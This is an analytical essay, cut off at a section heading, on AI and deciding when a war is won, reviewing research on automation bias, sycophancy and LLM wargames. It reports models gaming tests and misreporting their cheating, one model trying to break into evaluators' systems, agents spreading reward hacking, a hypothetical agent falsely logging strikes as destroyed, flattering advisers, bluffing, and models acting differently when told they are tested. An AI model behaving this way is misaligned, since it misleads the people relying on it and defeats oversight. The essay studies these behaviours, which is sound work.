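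Britain's AI Security Institute looked for cheating in its tests of hacking ability, which have rules about what a model may attack. The institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model examined tried to break the rules at least some of the time. When a setup error made one test impossible to solve, the model tried to get into the institute's own systems from the open internet. When the institute asked models about their conduct, they did not reliably admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. More capable models did not cheat consistently more or less, which the institute takes as evidence that the details of training matter a great deal.

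Agents can also pick up cheating from each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When agents learned that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 33 percent cheated in the first round, before they could see anyone else's work. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 percent cheated too. Even after seeing an AI reviewer reject a cheat, 34 percent still cheated.

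The results have almost no bearing on a military detector that labels pictures, because it cannot interfere with its own test. They are more relevant to agents, and Maven already includes a tool for building AI assistants. An officer might ask an agent to clear a backlog of 200 unconfirmed strikes by morning. If the system counts a strike as cleared once its form is complete, the agent could fill in all 200 forms as "destroyed" without examining the images. The damage total would go up overnight, and a leader would have no obvious way to tell why.

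There is no public evidence that this has happened in a war. The tests used computer tasks, and military networks may give agents less freedom and more supervision. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the view that cheating on minor tasks signals worse trouble when more is at stake. That is plausible, but neither set of tests measured this link. AISI does name military decision-making as a field where unintended actions could be very harmful. The large differences between models matter more immediately, because a low cheating rate in one model would be no assurance about its replacement. The Pentagon ordered its contractors to remove Anthropic's Claude, which had powered Maven's language features, after a dispute over how it could use the model.

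### Putting politics into the score

Designers can reply that if a score leaves out something important, they should add it. Maven's interface already shows where civilians are. Ukraine's points system has a political component. Using a drone to capture a soldier earns 120 points, ten times the reward for killing one, because Ukraine can exchange prisoners for its own captured soldiers. A target's score could likewise include likely civilian deaths, the effect on allies or the chance that a strike would wreck peace talks.

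Adding measures can help a lot. Suppose the program in the earlier example averages four scores, each with a correlation of 0.5 with the war aim, and their errors are unrelated. The average has a correlation of about 0.76. The best of 10,000 candidates would then contribute about 2.9 standard deviations more than an average target, instead of 1.9. But if all four scores come from the same drone video and share blind spots, the gain could be close to zero. Manheim and Garrabrant note that several measures together behave similarly to one, so even a good combination leaves some gap between the score and the war aim that can be exploited.

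Someone also has to decide how much each measure counts. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, divide decisions into prediction, which fills in missing information, and judgment, which sets the value of different outcomes. AI makes prediction easier, so organisations make more predictions and need more judgment about what to do with them. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect automation to work best where data is plentiful and the goal is clear, as in logistics. Where the goal is clear but the data is poor, they expect targeting errors. They think people keep the advantage in strategy and command, which usually combine poor data with difficult judgment. Deciding whether a war is won falls into the same category.

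*The More Dismal Science* (Lindsay 2024) explains why war is so different from business. A delivery company works within a system of money, contracts and courts. It can put a price on a late parcel, and its customers aren't trying to make its forecasts fail. War has no such system, and the enemy gains by hiding, lying and refusing to fight on the expected terms. Goldfarb and Lindsay predict that when AI gets good at solving a problem, a clever enemy will change the problem, so wars could drag on without a clear result. If the army in the rocket war could destroy every launcher within ten minutes, the enemy might turn to kidnapping. The army's border would then still be unsafe, even though its score against launchers was nearly perfect.

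Even a government facing a predictable enemy would have to choose between things it wants. In the bargaining model, it might seek more military power, lower costs, a larger share of what it is fighting over or less uncertainty about the result. Lindsay argues that it can't maximise all of these at once. For example, a way of finding launchers is more useful in battle if the enemy doesn't know about it. Revealing it might persuade the enemy to settle, but would also let the enemy take countermeasures. The model can't determine which matters more, because that depends on what the government values and how much risk it will accept.

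Some of this argument is out of date. When Goldfarb and Lindsay wrote in 2020 that AI was of little help in setting political objectives, most of its successes were in prediction. Today's language models can compare possible war aims and identify conflicts between them. Lindsay's argument also doesn't show that a partial attempt is worthless, since a score that counts civilian deaths may well be better than one that ignores them. The argument is strongest against the idea that a government could write down its aims once and leave software to pursue them. American aims in Afghanistan kept changing, and a system tuned to those of 2001 would have needed new weights each time.

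## How officers and leaders take advice from AI

A person still has to decide whether a war is won, mostly from other people's summaries. In the rocket war, an analyst might write that strikes have destroyed between 25 and 40 launchers and that the enemy may be saving its rockets. The report might add that a colleague thinks most of the remaining launchers have moved into tunnels, and that the enemy blew up an ammunition depot on Tuesday. A staff officer shortens the report for the division's commander, headquarters shortens it again, and the head of government hears a few sentences. By then "between 25 and 40" may have become "40". The colleague's view may have been dropped when someone asked for a single agreed assessment, and the depot may have gone into a supply report the leader never sees.

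A report can become more optimistic as it is summarized, even if nobody lies. Suppose it passes through four summaries, each of which has a 90 percent chance of keeping any given success but only a 70 percent chance of keeping any given doubt or setback. On average, the leader would receive about 66 percent of the successes and 24 percent of the doubts and setbacks. If the original report had an even mix of good and bad news, the leader's version would have almost three times as much good news as bad.

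Those percentages are invented, but they show how AI summaries could help or harm. If a language model turned the analyst's full report directly into the leader's briefing, one cut would replace four, and 70 percent of the doubts would get through. If each level of command used the same model to shorten what it received, the model would probably leave out the same kinds of thing every time. Human officers have more varied habits, and one who worried about ammunition might ask about the depot.

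Large governments also have several chains of advice. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, "war"*, point out that the United States has 18 intelligence organisations, many of them rivals, and expect them to build their own AI systems. In a nuclear crisis, a president might then receive competing AI assessments, or a blend reduced to what they have in common. The same could happen in a long conventional war. Suppose one agency estimates a 20 percent chance that the enemy will collapse within three months, and another estimates 80 percent. A summary that gives even odds would present a view neither agency holds and hide a disagreement that might have led the leader to ask more questions.

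### Cadets, officers and machine advice

A summary's effect on a decision depends on how readily people believe it. People can be prone to accepting a machine's output when other evidence should prompt doubt, which is called automation bias, or to rejecting its advice even when it is reliable, which is called algorithm aversion.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, looked for both among 236 US Army cadets at West Point. The cadets took a test in May 2025, and the researchers compared them with 702 members of the public in nine countries who had taken it in 2022. Both groups averaged about 22 years old, and everyone had attended university. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own side or the enemy, using the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. They did five practice rounds, then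 five easier and five harder ones.

After each decision, participants usually received advice and could change their answer. The advice was either right or wrong, and it came from an AI or a human analyst that the researchers described as either extensively tested or still in training. These combinations made eight conditions, and in a ninth, participants received no advice.

The main results come from the easier rounds with AI advice, where participants could check the answer against the picture. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of these rounds, and the public did so in 9.0 percent. But the AI's advice was right in about half the rounds, so these figures understate how often wrong advice changed people's minds. Using a statistical model of only the rounds with wrong advice, adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI, Kahn and colleagues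 estimated rates of 8.3 percent for the cadets and 18.2 percent for the public.

The cadets also responded more than members of the public to signs of the adviser's quality. They changed their answers in 8.5 percent of rounds when they heard that the adviser was extensively tested, and in 4.6 percent when they heard it was still in training. Members of the public switched at almost the same rate whatever they heard about testing. Whether the adviser was a human or a machine made little difference to the cadets.

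The public's practice scores complicate the comparison. They averaged 52 percent, barely above chance, while the cadets' averaged 77 percent. Someone who can't tell the aircraft apart has good reason to take advice, even if it turns out to be wrong. The difference remains after the statistical model adjusts for these scores, so the public's weaker skill at identifying aircraft probably isn't the whole explanation.

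Kahn and colleagues also report nearly equal algorithm aversion, at 44.4 percent of rounds for cadets and 45.1 percent for the public. They conclude that whatever protects cadets from bad advice does not make them readier to accept good advice. These percentages are probably much too high. The cadets' figure is a share of 516 rounds, close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4/9 is about 524), so the count of cadets who "rejected" correct advice seems to include those who already had the right answer and kept it. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about refusing good advice, though it remains fairly good evidence about accepting bad advice.

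The result is encouraging for trained officers, but narrow. The cadets were students in no danger, answering a 12-minute survey for a little course credit. They could also check the advice against a picture, which leaders judging whether a war is won cannot do. Experience might even make officers more prone to automation bias. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues quote, found that people make more automation-bias errors with a machine that is always very accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. An officer who has seen Maven correctly identify trucks for a year may give too much weight to a forecast on the same screen of when the enemy will give up.

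A more realistic test comes from *Black Box Warfare* (2026), which used a replica of a real targeting system in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky (2026), one of the researchers, reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when the same kind of information came from software. The gap was widest when the strike would do great harm to civilians, and it closed when participants got more detail. The researchers found no automation bias.

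That is hard to reconcile with reports that Israeli officers in Gaza spent about 20 seconds on each target that the Lavender system proposed. *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom* (Renic, 2026) treats those reports as a warning about human oversight. Kahn and colleagues think the early reporting was probably wrong, and that the targeting reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. If so, the officers may not have been biased. Their superiors would have decided how much error to tolerate, and an experiment on individuals would not detect that decision.

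In October 2023, Lushenko (2026, *AI, trust, and the war room*) surveyed students at the Army and Naval War Colleges, the officers from whom the United States will choose its generals and admirals. He asked them to imagine a large war in which the US Army adopted a new AI technology against an equally strong enemy. Each officer read nine descriptions of the technology, which varied at random on nine features, and rated their trust in each version. On a scale from 0 to 1, the highest level of civilian deaths lowered trust by 0.31 compared with almost none. Maximum precision raised trust by 0.11 compared with moderate precision, and international regulation raised it by 0.09 compared with no regulation. Full autonomy lowered trust by 0.09 compared with control shared between human and machine. A high contribution to the mission raised trust by only 0.05 compared with a medium one.

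Lushenko presents these as findings about strategic decisions, but the officers rated a technology used by an army in the field, not an adviser on whether to make peace. He leaves experiments about war termination to later research. One officer wanted more than 95 percent accuracy from any strike system that had no accountable human. Nobody could calculate such a figure for a program that forecasts when an enemy will give up, because too few comparable wars exist to test it on.

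### Why models agree with their users

Aircraft identification has a right answer that does not depend on who is asking, but a language model's answer can change with the user's wording. Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear.

Sycophancy comes partly from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains models on human approval. People choose the answer they prefer from each pair, and a separate reward model learns to predict their choices. Developers then adjust the language model to earn high scores from the reward model. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) notes that sycophancy often gets stronger at this stage, although it is meant to make models behave better. If people tend to favour answers that accept their premises, the reward model can learn to reward agreement for its own sake.

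A simplified version of the standard mathematics shows how a small preference can grow. Let p be the share of raters who prefer an answer that agrees with a false premise over one that corrects it. Developers penalise the model for moving away from its original behaviour, and β is the strength of that penalty. Training then changes the odds that the model will agree:

new odds = old odds × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

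Suppose the untrained model agrees with a false premise 20 percent of the time, which is odds of 1 to 4, and 60 percent of raters prefer agreement. With β at 0.2, training multiplies the odds by 1.5 to the fifth power, or about 7.6. The model then agrees about 65 percent of the time, slightly above the share of raters who preferred agreement. If 60 percent of raters had preferred the correction, the same training would have cut agreement from 20 percent to about 3 percent. The outcome therefore depends largely on whether raters reward answers they do not like.

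Measurements from 2025 and 2026 found sycophancy in widely used models. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) reviews several of them. Chen and colleagues (2025) found that, in the worst case, models complied with illogical medical requests 100 percent of the time. Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that models endorsed either side of a moral conflict, depending on whose version they received. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it made the model too flattering to be reliable.

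*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) cites a paper in *Nature* which found that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic, and another paper which found that context from the interaction often increases sycophancy. Both findings are relevant to a leader's assistant, because a head of government would probably want it to be polite and to remember earlier conversations. None of these measurements involved military systems, and developers have since replaced many of the models. The results show that models can be sycophantic and that training affects this tendency, but not how strong it would be in a war room.

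### How close are we to victory?

Suppose the leader in the rocket war asks an AI assistant, "How close are we to victory?" The leader is assuming that victory is coming and hasn't defined it. The assistant has data showing that strikes destroyed 40 of an estimated 60 launchers and that rocket landings fell from 60 a week to 20. It replies that victory is close because the number of launchers and the rate of rocket fire have both fallen by two-thirds.

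Both figures may be right, but the reply has replaced the war aim, a lasting quiet on the border, with the destruction of launchers. The leader did not choose this new definition of victory and may not notice it. The estimate of 60 launchers also dates from before the war, so it leaves out any the enemy has built since.

Suppose a leader asks an AI assistant how much longer the war will take. The assistant estimates six months, and the leader objects that the generals expect to finish within weeks. A sycophantic assistant might apologise and revise its estimate to six weeks, although it has received no new evidence about the enemy. The leader can then tell the cabinet that the generals and the AI agree. The cabinet will count this as two opinions in favour of fighting on for six weeks, although the AI changed its estimate only to match the generals' view.

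A more useful reply would have started with the aim. It might have said that rocket fire was down by two-thirds, that no one could tell from the data whether the enemy was running out of rockets or saving them, and that the chance of a quiet border a year after withdrawal was perhaps one in four. It would have been less pleasant to read, and some raters would have marked it down for not answering the question.

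An adviser's "yes, victory is close" is strong evidence only if the adviser says it much more often when victory is close than when it isn't. Suppose a leader starts out thinking there is an even chance that victory is close. An honest adviser might say yes 80 percent of the time when it is and 20 percent of the time when it isn't, so a yes should raise the leader's confidence to 80 percent. A sycophantic adviser might say yes 90 percent of the time when victory is close and 80 percent of the time when it isn't, so a yes should raise confidence only to about 53 percent. A leader who mistakes the sycophantic adviser for the honest one will be far too confident after hearing yes.

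AI may also give a leader who thinks a war is hopeless, and asks how to get out, a list of reasons to concede. If leaders on both sides are hopeful, it may encourage both. In the bargaining example where each side began with even odds and faced costs of 0.1, no deal would be possible if flattery raised each leader's estimate of their own chance of winning by just over ten percentage points.

This conversation is invented, but there is a market for something like it. Erskine and Miller recount that in 2024 Palantir announced it would bring Anthropic's models to American defence and intelligence agencies, promising better intelligence analysis and help for officials making decisions.

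### From starting wars to ending them

Most research on AI advice to heads of government concerns the decision to go to war. Erskine and Miller expect AI to influence such decisions soon, though they concede that this is still speculative. They fear that leaders will defer to programs that appear to reason as people do. They describe language models as simply predicting the next symbol, which understates what current models can do. But their fear doesn't depend on that description, because deferring to even a very capable adviser is dangerous if the leader has asked it the wrong question.

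The just war tradition, the body of thought about when war is morally permissible, holds that a government should not fight without a reasonable prospect of success. Renic focuses on this principle and accepts that people judge their prospects badly. They usually overestimate their own chances, and sometimes they wrongly dismiss a defender's, as many experts did when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. AI could collect more evidence, and it has no grievances to avenge.

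Renic nevertheless thinks AI would make leaders worse at judging when a war is won. Morale, will and luck help decide wars, but they can't be counted the way tanks and money can. What counts as success also varies too much from one war to the next for past cases to be a reliable guide. He worries more that leaders will stop discussing what success is. In Libya in 2011, software would have correctly predicted that NATO's side would beat Muammar Gaddafi's forces, but it would not have prompted anyone to ask what would become of the country, which collapsed afterward.

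Much of this also applies to ending a war, because a leader deciding whether to fight on needs a forecast too. Renic notes that what counts as success can change during a war. Ukraine might count survival as an independent state as success, or the recovery of the land it has lost since 2022, or the return of Crimea. Someone has to choose one of these goals before a program can estimate the odds of success.

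The worry is weaker in one respect once a war has begun, because fighting produces new evidence about both sides and software is good at sorting it. But that evidence may not show whether the war is won. Between 2019 and 2021, American special forces tested a program in Afghanistan that reportedly predicted insurgent attacks with about 70 percent accuracy, but its predictions did not show whether the Afghan army would keep fighting alone.

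The worry is stronger in another respect, because a leader can go wrong during a war without receiving any bad advice. Before a war, bad advice does harm by persuading a government to act, but once a war has begun, the fighting continues unless someone stops it. Research on automation bias separates errors of commission, in which people follow a machine's wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the machine gave no alert. A leader who fights on because no report showed that the war aim was becoming unattainable has made an error of omission. Kahn and colleagues could measure only errors of commission, so the West Point results offer little reassurance about errors of omission.

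Renic also warns of action bias, the tendency to do something when doing nothing would be better. His example is the goalkeeper who dives for a penalty when standing still might save it. During a war, a screen full of targets makes another strike the obvious choice, while the option of opening talks does not appear there. *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, from the Canadian research institute CIGI, similarly warns that people deliberate less when they associate success with the speed and scale of targeting.

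Erskine and Davis, as summarised by Erskine and Miller, think that states which build AI into their deliberations may become worse at learning and less responsive to outside criticism. This could make long wars harder to end, because Stanley found that they tend to end when new people take over policy. If Eisenhower had inherited a system built on Truman's assumptions about Korea, he might have found it harder to see the war differently. This is conjecture, and a new president could also order a new system.

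Renic's best historical evidence is the body count in Vietnam, which shows that people can narrow the meaning of success without AI. Whether AI would make them do it more is still a matter of argument, since nobody has tested its effect on people deciding when to stop a war.

### Human flattery

Leaders already get bad advice from people who want to please them. On 20 November 2025 Russia's chief of the general staff, Valery Gerasimov, told President Putin that Russian forces had captured Kupiansk, a town in north-eastern Ukraine. Ukraine denied it, and on 12 December President Zelensky released a video of himself at the entrance to the town, while Ukrainian troops were retaking much of it. Putin kept insisting that Russia held Kupiansk.

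Outsiders can't tell whether Gerasimov believed his report, whether officers below him had exaggerated, or whether Putin minded if it was false. Washington was pressing Ukraine to accept a peace plan that same week, so Moscow had a reason to look unstoppable. But if Putin believed the report, he misjudged how fast his army was advancing when he had to decide what terms to accept. Aides can also flatter a leader by choosing which true information to show. The daily strike videos shown to President Trump during the Iran war may be an example.

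AI might be better than officers at reporting a defeat, because it has no career to protect and can't be imprisoned for doing so. It could check a claim that the army had taken a town against drone footage showing whose soldiers were in the streets, and put any contradiction at the top of the leader's briefing. Erskine and Miller cite the philosopher Karina Vold's argument that AI could also help offset commanders' fatigue and emotion. Researchers can measure flattery in a model's answers by asking it the same question in a hundred different ways, which would be impractical with a general.

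Officers who would send a false report would often also control the AI's data and decide who saw its output. If a leader punishes bad news, staff might also adjust the software until it stops producing any. Renic accepts that AI may be immune to groupthink, but a sycophantic model can infer the group's opinion from the wording of a question and agree with it.

Even candid advice does not help if officers ignore it. In 1988 the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, trusted their own mistaken judgment. A general staff could likewise dismiss a sound warning that a war is going badly. Shereshevsky found that more detail closed the gap in trust, which suggests that a probability given without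 supporting detail would be especially easy to dismiss.

Leaders may also cite the AI when it predicts victory and point out its limits when it doesn't. A leader who started a war has a strong reason to hope that it is going well. The West Point test could not have detected this selectivity, because the cadets had no reason to hope that an aircraft belonged to one side or the other.

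## How language models handle concession in simulated wars

Without such tests on people, the nearest evidence comes from simulated wars in which language models play the leaders themselves. These games record every decision, so they show whether a model ever offers a ceasefire or makes a concession.

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash in a simulated nuclear crisis. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, making 21 games and 329 turns in total. One player led State Alpha, which had better technology and more nuclear weapons, and the other led State Beta, which had a much larger army. Payne based the two sides loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960.

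Each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. They moved at the same time and picked from a ladder of 30 actions. The models saw only descriptions of the actions, but each had a hidden number that Payne used for scoring. These are some of them:

| Action | Hidden number | What it meant |
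|---|---|---|
| Complete surrender | −95 | Withdraw unconditionally and pay reparations |
| Diplomatic de-escalation | −15 | Cease military activity and propose a ceasefire |
| Minimal concession | −5 | Make symbolic gestures of restraint |
| Return to start line | 0 | Move all forces back to their pre-crisis positions |
| Major conventional operations | 80 | Launch a full-scale assault |
| Limited nuclear use | 450 | Strike a military target with a tactical nuclear weapon |
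| Strategic nuclear war | 1,000 | Attack the enemy's capital and population centres |

After each turn, the side with the more aggressive action gained territory, roughly in proportion to the gap between the two numbers. A side that got 5 points ahead on territory won at once. Otherwise, the side with more territory at the end of the game won. The limit was 40 turns, except in 12 games that had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns. Payne also added accidents, which gave any nuclear-level action a 5 to 15 percent chance of becoming one to three steps more severe.

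### Eight options that no model chose

The models made about 650 choices and never picked any of the eight options from minimal concession to complete surrender. The most accommodating action they took was a return to the start line, which they chose 45 times (6.9 percent). They sometimes reduced the level of violence but never offered a ceasefire, even when losing. In one game, two copies of GPT-5.2 played all 40 turns without escalating beyond a warning that nuclear weapons were under consideration. One side slowly lost ground throughout, and neither proposed to stop.

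At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games, and this seldom made the opponent back down. Opponents de-escalated after 25 percent of the 268 nuclear-level actions. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) gives 25 percent as the rate after an enemy used nuclear weapons, but the figure also covers alerts, tests and threats. The rate after actual nuclear use was 18 percent in Payne's main text and 14 percent (4 of 28 cases) in an appendix. The opponents that de-escalated only reduced their violence and conceded nothing.

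GPT-5.2 was much more aggressive in games with a deadline. It lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of eight with a deadline. It used nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. In one game over mineral deposits, it was behind on the last turn, wrote that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat", launched a tactical nuclear strike and won. Leaders also face deadlines, such as elections, and advice that became this much more aggressive as one approached could prolong a war.

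Payne warns that each deadline came with its own scenario, so the scenarios may explain part of the change. But *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) found a similar effect in a different game. With models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, war became more likely when the game had a known end point.

### Did a concession earn anything?

Payne suggests that training may teach models to escalate but not to capitulate, or that models may treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. A simpler explanation is that the rules of the game did not reward concession. If Alpha proposed a ceasefire while Beta launched a full assault, Beta gained ground and Alpha got nothing for its proposal. If both proposed a ceasefire, no ground changed hands and the game continued until one side won. The rules did not let the two sides end the game by dividing the territory.

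The game also left out most of the costs of war. Fighting wore down both sides' forces, but a winner with a ruined army did as well as one that had barely fought. In the bargaining model, those costs create a range of deals that both sides prefer to fighting on. Without them, and with no way to divide the prize, the players had no such deal to reach.

The models took the score into account in their reasoning. In one game GPT-5.2 wrote that it was losing on "the only victory metric (territory)". Payne explains that territory stood for strategic advantage of every kind, so in this game it was both the measure of success and the war aim. The results therefore can't show whether a model would confuse the two in a war where they differ.

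The prompts also discouraged concession. In one scenario, backing down would cause allies to defect. The minerals scenario ruled out partial victory. In another, defeat would mean imprisonment or execution for the leaders, and in another, the side that hesitated faced annihilation. No model conceded, whether losing meant destruction or lost prestige. The character sketches added to the pressure by describing Alpha's president as worried about appearing weak and Beta's premier as having staked his reputation on challenging the established order.

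Payne responds to the charge that he steered the models by pointing out that the same prompts produced very different behaviour. Claude escalated in a controlled way, GPT-5.2 held back until a deadline approached, and Gemini was erratic. This is a good answer for escalation in general but not for concession, because there all three models behaved identically.

The rules probably do not fully explain why the models never conceded, though. A minimal concession scored only 5 points below a return to the start line, on a scale that went up to 1,000, so a player making one would have given up almost no territory. A player hoping to calm an opponent might have tried it at least once in 650 choices. Human players might have done so, but Payne ran no games with people for comparison.

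The line between restraint and concession is also debatable. A side that has captured ground gives up more by pulling all its forces back to the start line than by making a symbolic gesture, yet only the gesture counts as a concession on Payne's ladder. But some of the 45 returns to the start line gave up nothing. Claude, for example, chose one on the first turn of a game, before it had any gains to surrender.

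### Disputes over the cause

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, object to treating games like Payne's as evidence about human crises, because wargames exist to study human judgment. They accept that the games reveal something about models, and the escalation does not surprise them. The classic texts on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and governments exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons. Strategists have written much less about how to end a nuclear war after limited use, or how to tolerate defeat. If models learned their reluctance to concede from these texts, that reluctance could also affect their advice. But Panda and Reddie admit that nobody can be sure how a model weighs its training data.

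League and Dawson (2026), of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, suspect in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that escalation comes from the game instead. They ran a border crisis between two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, with AI players who set their own goals. The players found a way out of the crisis, and did so again after Red received extra tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson then told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the players began using nuclear weapons.

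A government at war might well give its own software that instruction. But League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and their players wrote their moves freely instead of choosing from a list. They say they do not know which of these differences from Payne's game mattered, and propose a few hundred runs with one model and one scenario to find out.

Leo Keay's simulations also suggest that results depend on the set-up. In RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, he describes simulating wars, such as one between America and China over Taiwan, hundreds of times. They end most often in stalemate, a pause or coercive bargaining. Keay gives his model military doctrine, historical cases and findings from wargames, and requires it to weigh escalation against restraint. This probably makes the simulations more realistic, but a model that has to consider restraint will presumably show more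 of it.

*Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises Payne's totals for counting accidents in the game as the models' own behaviour. Players reached strategic nuclear war three times, twice by accident. The criticism is fair, although Payne's text says which two were accidents. The accidents don't affect the finding on concession, because they changed only nuclear-level actions and always made them more severe.

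Payne cautions that 21 games are too few for firm statistics, that his scenarios cover only a few possible crises, and that newer models may behave differently. Developers have since replaced all three models he tested.

### A game in which peace earns points

*Age of LLM* (Ricci, 2026) tested 15 models, most of them newer than Payne's, in a game where they could negotiate an end to the war. Two players race to destroy each other's base with tanks or a nuclear bomb, and neither can see most of what the other is doing. A win earns 3 points and a loss earns none. If both sides agree to peace, the game ends at once and each gets 1 point. A player can also issue an ultimatum, and an opponent who accepts it loses but gets half a point.

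Ricci's models made many offers but accepted very few. Over 54 games they accepted 1 of 14 peace proposals, 3 of 46 ceasefires and 3 of 59 ultimatums. Payne's models proposed no ceasefires. This may be because an offer in Payne's game took the place of that turn's military action, while in Ricci's it did not. The two studies also used different models, which could explain the difference.

Refusing peace was usually sensible. A player with an even chance of winning could expect 1.5 points from fighting on, against 1 point from peace. Peace was better only for a player with less than a one-in-three chance of winning. The two sides' chances add up to about 1, so they can't both be that low. Both sides would therefore prefer peace only if at least one underestimated its chances. Ceasefires were risky because they stopped tank attacks for three turns but still allowed a nuclear launch.

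The only peace agreement came in a game between DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM 5.2. DeepSeek had a working missile silo and 24 of the 25 units of uranium it needed for a bomb. It claimed to have 25 and threatened to launch unless GLM agreed to peace. GLM had only 11 units and accepted. Ricci calls this the one case of successful deterrence through messages, but DeepSeek also seems to have stopped too early, since it settled for 1 point when it was probably a turn or two from winning 3.

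Ricci's prompt may have discouraged peace, since it presented tanks and the bomb as the ways to win and peace as a way to force a draw. The rules also changed while the games were under way. A fairer test of whether language models can end a war would use a game in which peace leaves both sides better off than fighting on. The bargaining model assumes that such a peace is usually possible in real wars.

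### When the odds drive the advice

In *The Prompt War* (2025), Maxim Chupilkin of Oxford examined which facts make a model more likely to recommend war. Chupilkin wrote five scenarios, including a pre-emptive war and a humanitarian intervention, and varied seven facts in each, such as the chance of victory and the expected number of deaths, to produce 640 versions. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini rated each version 100 times on a scale from 0 (definitely do not invade) to 100 (definitely invade).

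The average rating was about 35. Raising domestic support from 25 to 65 percent added 26 points, and raising the chance of a quick victory from 30 percent or less to 70 percent or more added 23. Negative consequences had much smaller effects. Universal international condemnation lowered the rating by 9 points, heavy military losses by 8, a severe economic shock by 7 and heavy civilian deaths by 6.

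Chupilkin tried one of the scenarios on four other models. The results varied a good deal, though Chupilkin describes them as remarkably consistent. GPT-4o almost never favoured invasion, and better odds of victory added less than 2 points to its rating. Claude Sonnet 3.5 favoured invasion less when victory was more likely.

Chupilkin's follow-up, *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026), provides better evidence. It covers 20 newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. For 17 of them, the probability of success was the largest influence on willingness to start a war. Chupilkin then added one sentence telling the models that this was a test of their alignment with human values. Average willingness fell from 21 to 7 out of 100, and civilian deaths became the largest influence for 12 models, mainly because the models gave less weight to success and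 domestic support. An army that tests a model in an obvious way may therefore underestimate how much the model's advice will depend on the odds of success.

Giving weight to the odds makes sense, and the just war tradition requires it, but it is dangerous when the odds are wrong. In both experiments the model received a forecast and could not check it. Suppose an army's real chance of victory is 30 percent, but reports full of burnt launchers lead to a forecast of 70 percent. This error would raise GPT-4o-mini's average rating by about 23 points, almost enough to offset the combined effect of heavy military losses, a severe economic shock and universal condemnation.

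The leader would then have an optimistic report and an AI recommendation that seemed to confirm it, even though the recommendation was based on the same report. A sycophantic model could make this worse by presenting the leader's hopes as its forecast. The effect might be strongest in popular wars, because better odds added 31 points when domestic support was high and only 15 when it was low. This is an inference, since both experiments were about starting a war, not ending one.

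### Reducing escalation with a few words

In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) tried to make a model less aggressive without retraining it. They used a wargame from a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues, in which all five models tested tended to escalate. In the game, a single model plays eight countries for 14 days, and each country chooses from 27 kinds of action. Each action has an escalation score, ranging from −2 for steps such as opening peace talks to 60 for a nuclear attack.

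Elbaum and Panter used Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, which they expected to be hard to restrain. They tried lowering its temperature, a setting that controls how random its answers are. They also tried adding fewer than 50 words to its instructions. They ran each version ten times.

| Version | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged, with a temperature of 1 | 6.37 | |
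| Temperature of 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature of 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Asked to balance its objectives against the risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Asked to think about ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |

A short summary of research on escalation had much less effect, with a reduction of about 8 percent. The request to think about de-escalation eliminated nuclear attacks. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict the use of language models in national security are premature.

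The results show that a user can make at least one model much less aggressive, but they don't show that its decisions improve. Elbaum and Panter acknowledge that the game had no way to measure whether countries achieved their objectives. A prompt that cuts escalation by half might save a leader from a pointless offensive, or it might encourage the leader to accept worse terms than the enemy would have offered.

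Prompt wording can also make models more aggressive. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) tested eight newer models in a dispute over Greenland, and all of them escalated more after a prompt that primed them for coercion. Mistral Large 3, for example, escalated in 5 percent of rounds without the priming and in 21 percent with it. A prompt that stressed norms reduced escalation.

Even the language of a prompt can change what a model recommends. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gave nine models the final decision in a scripted crisis and varied only the prompt's language. According to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often in Japanese than in English. A staff officer who writes the instructions for a leader's AI assistant could therefore change its advice about whether to fight on, and the leader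 might never see those instructions.

### From player to adviser

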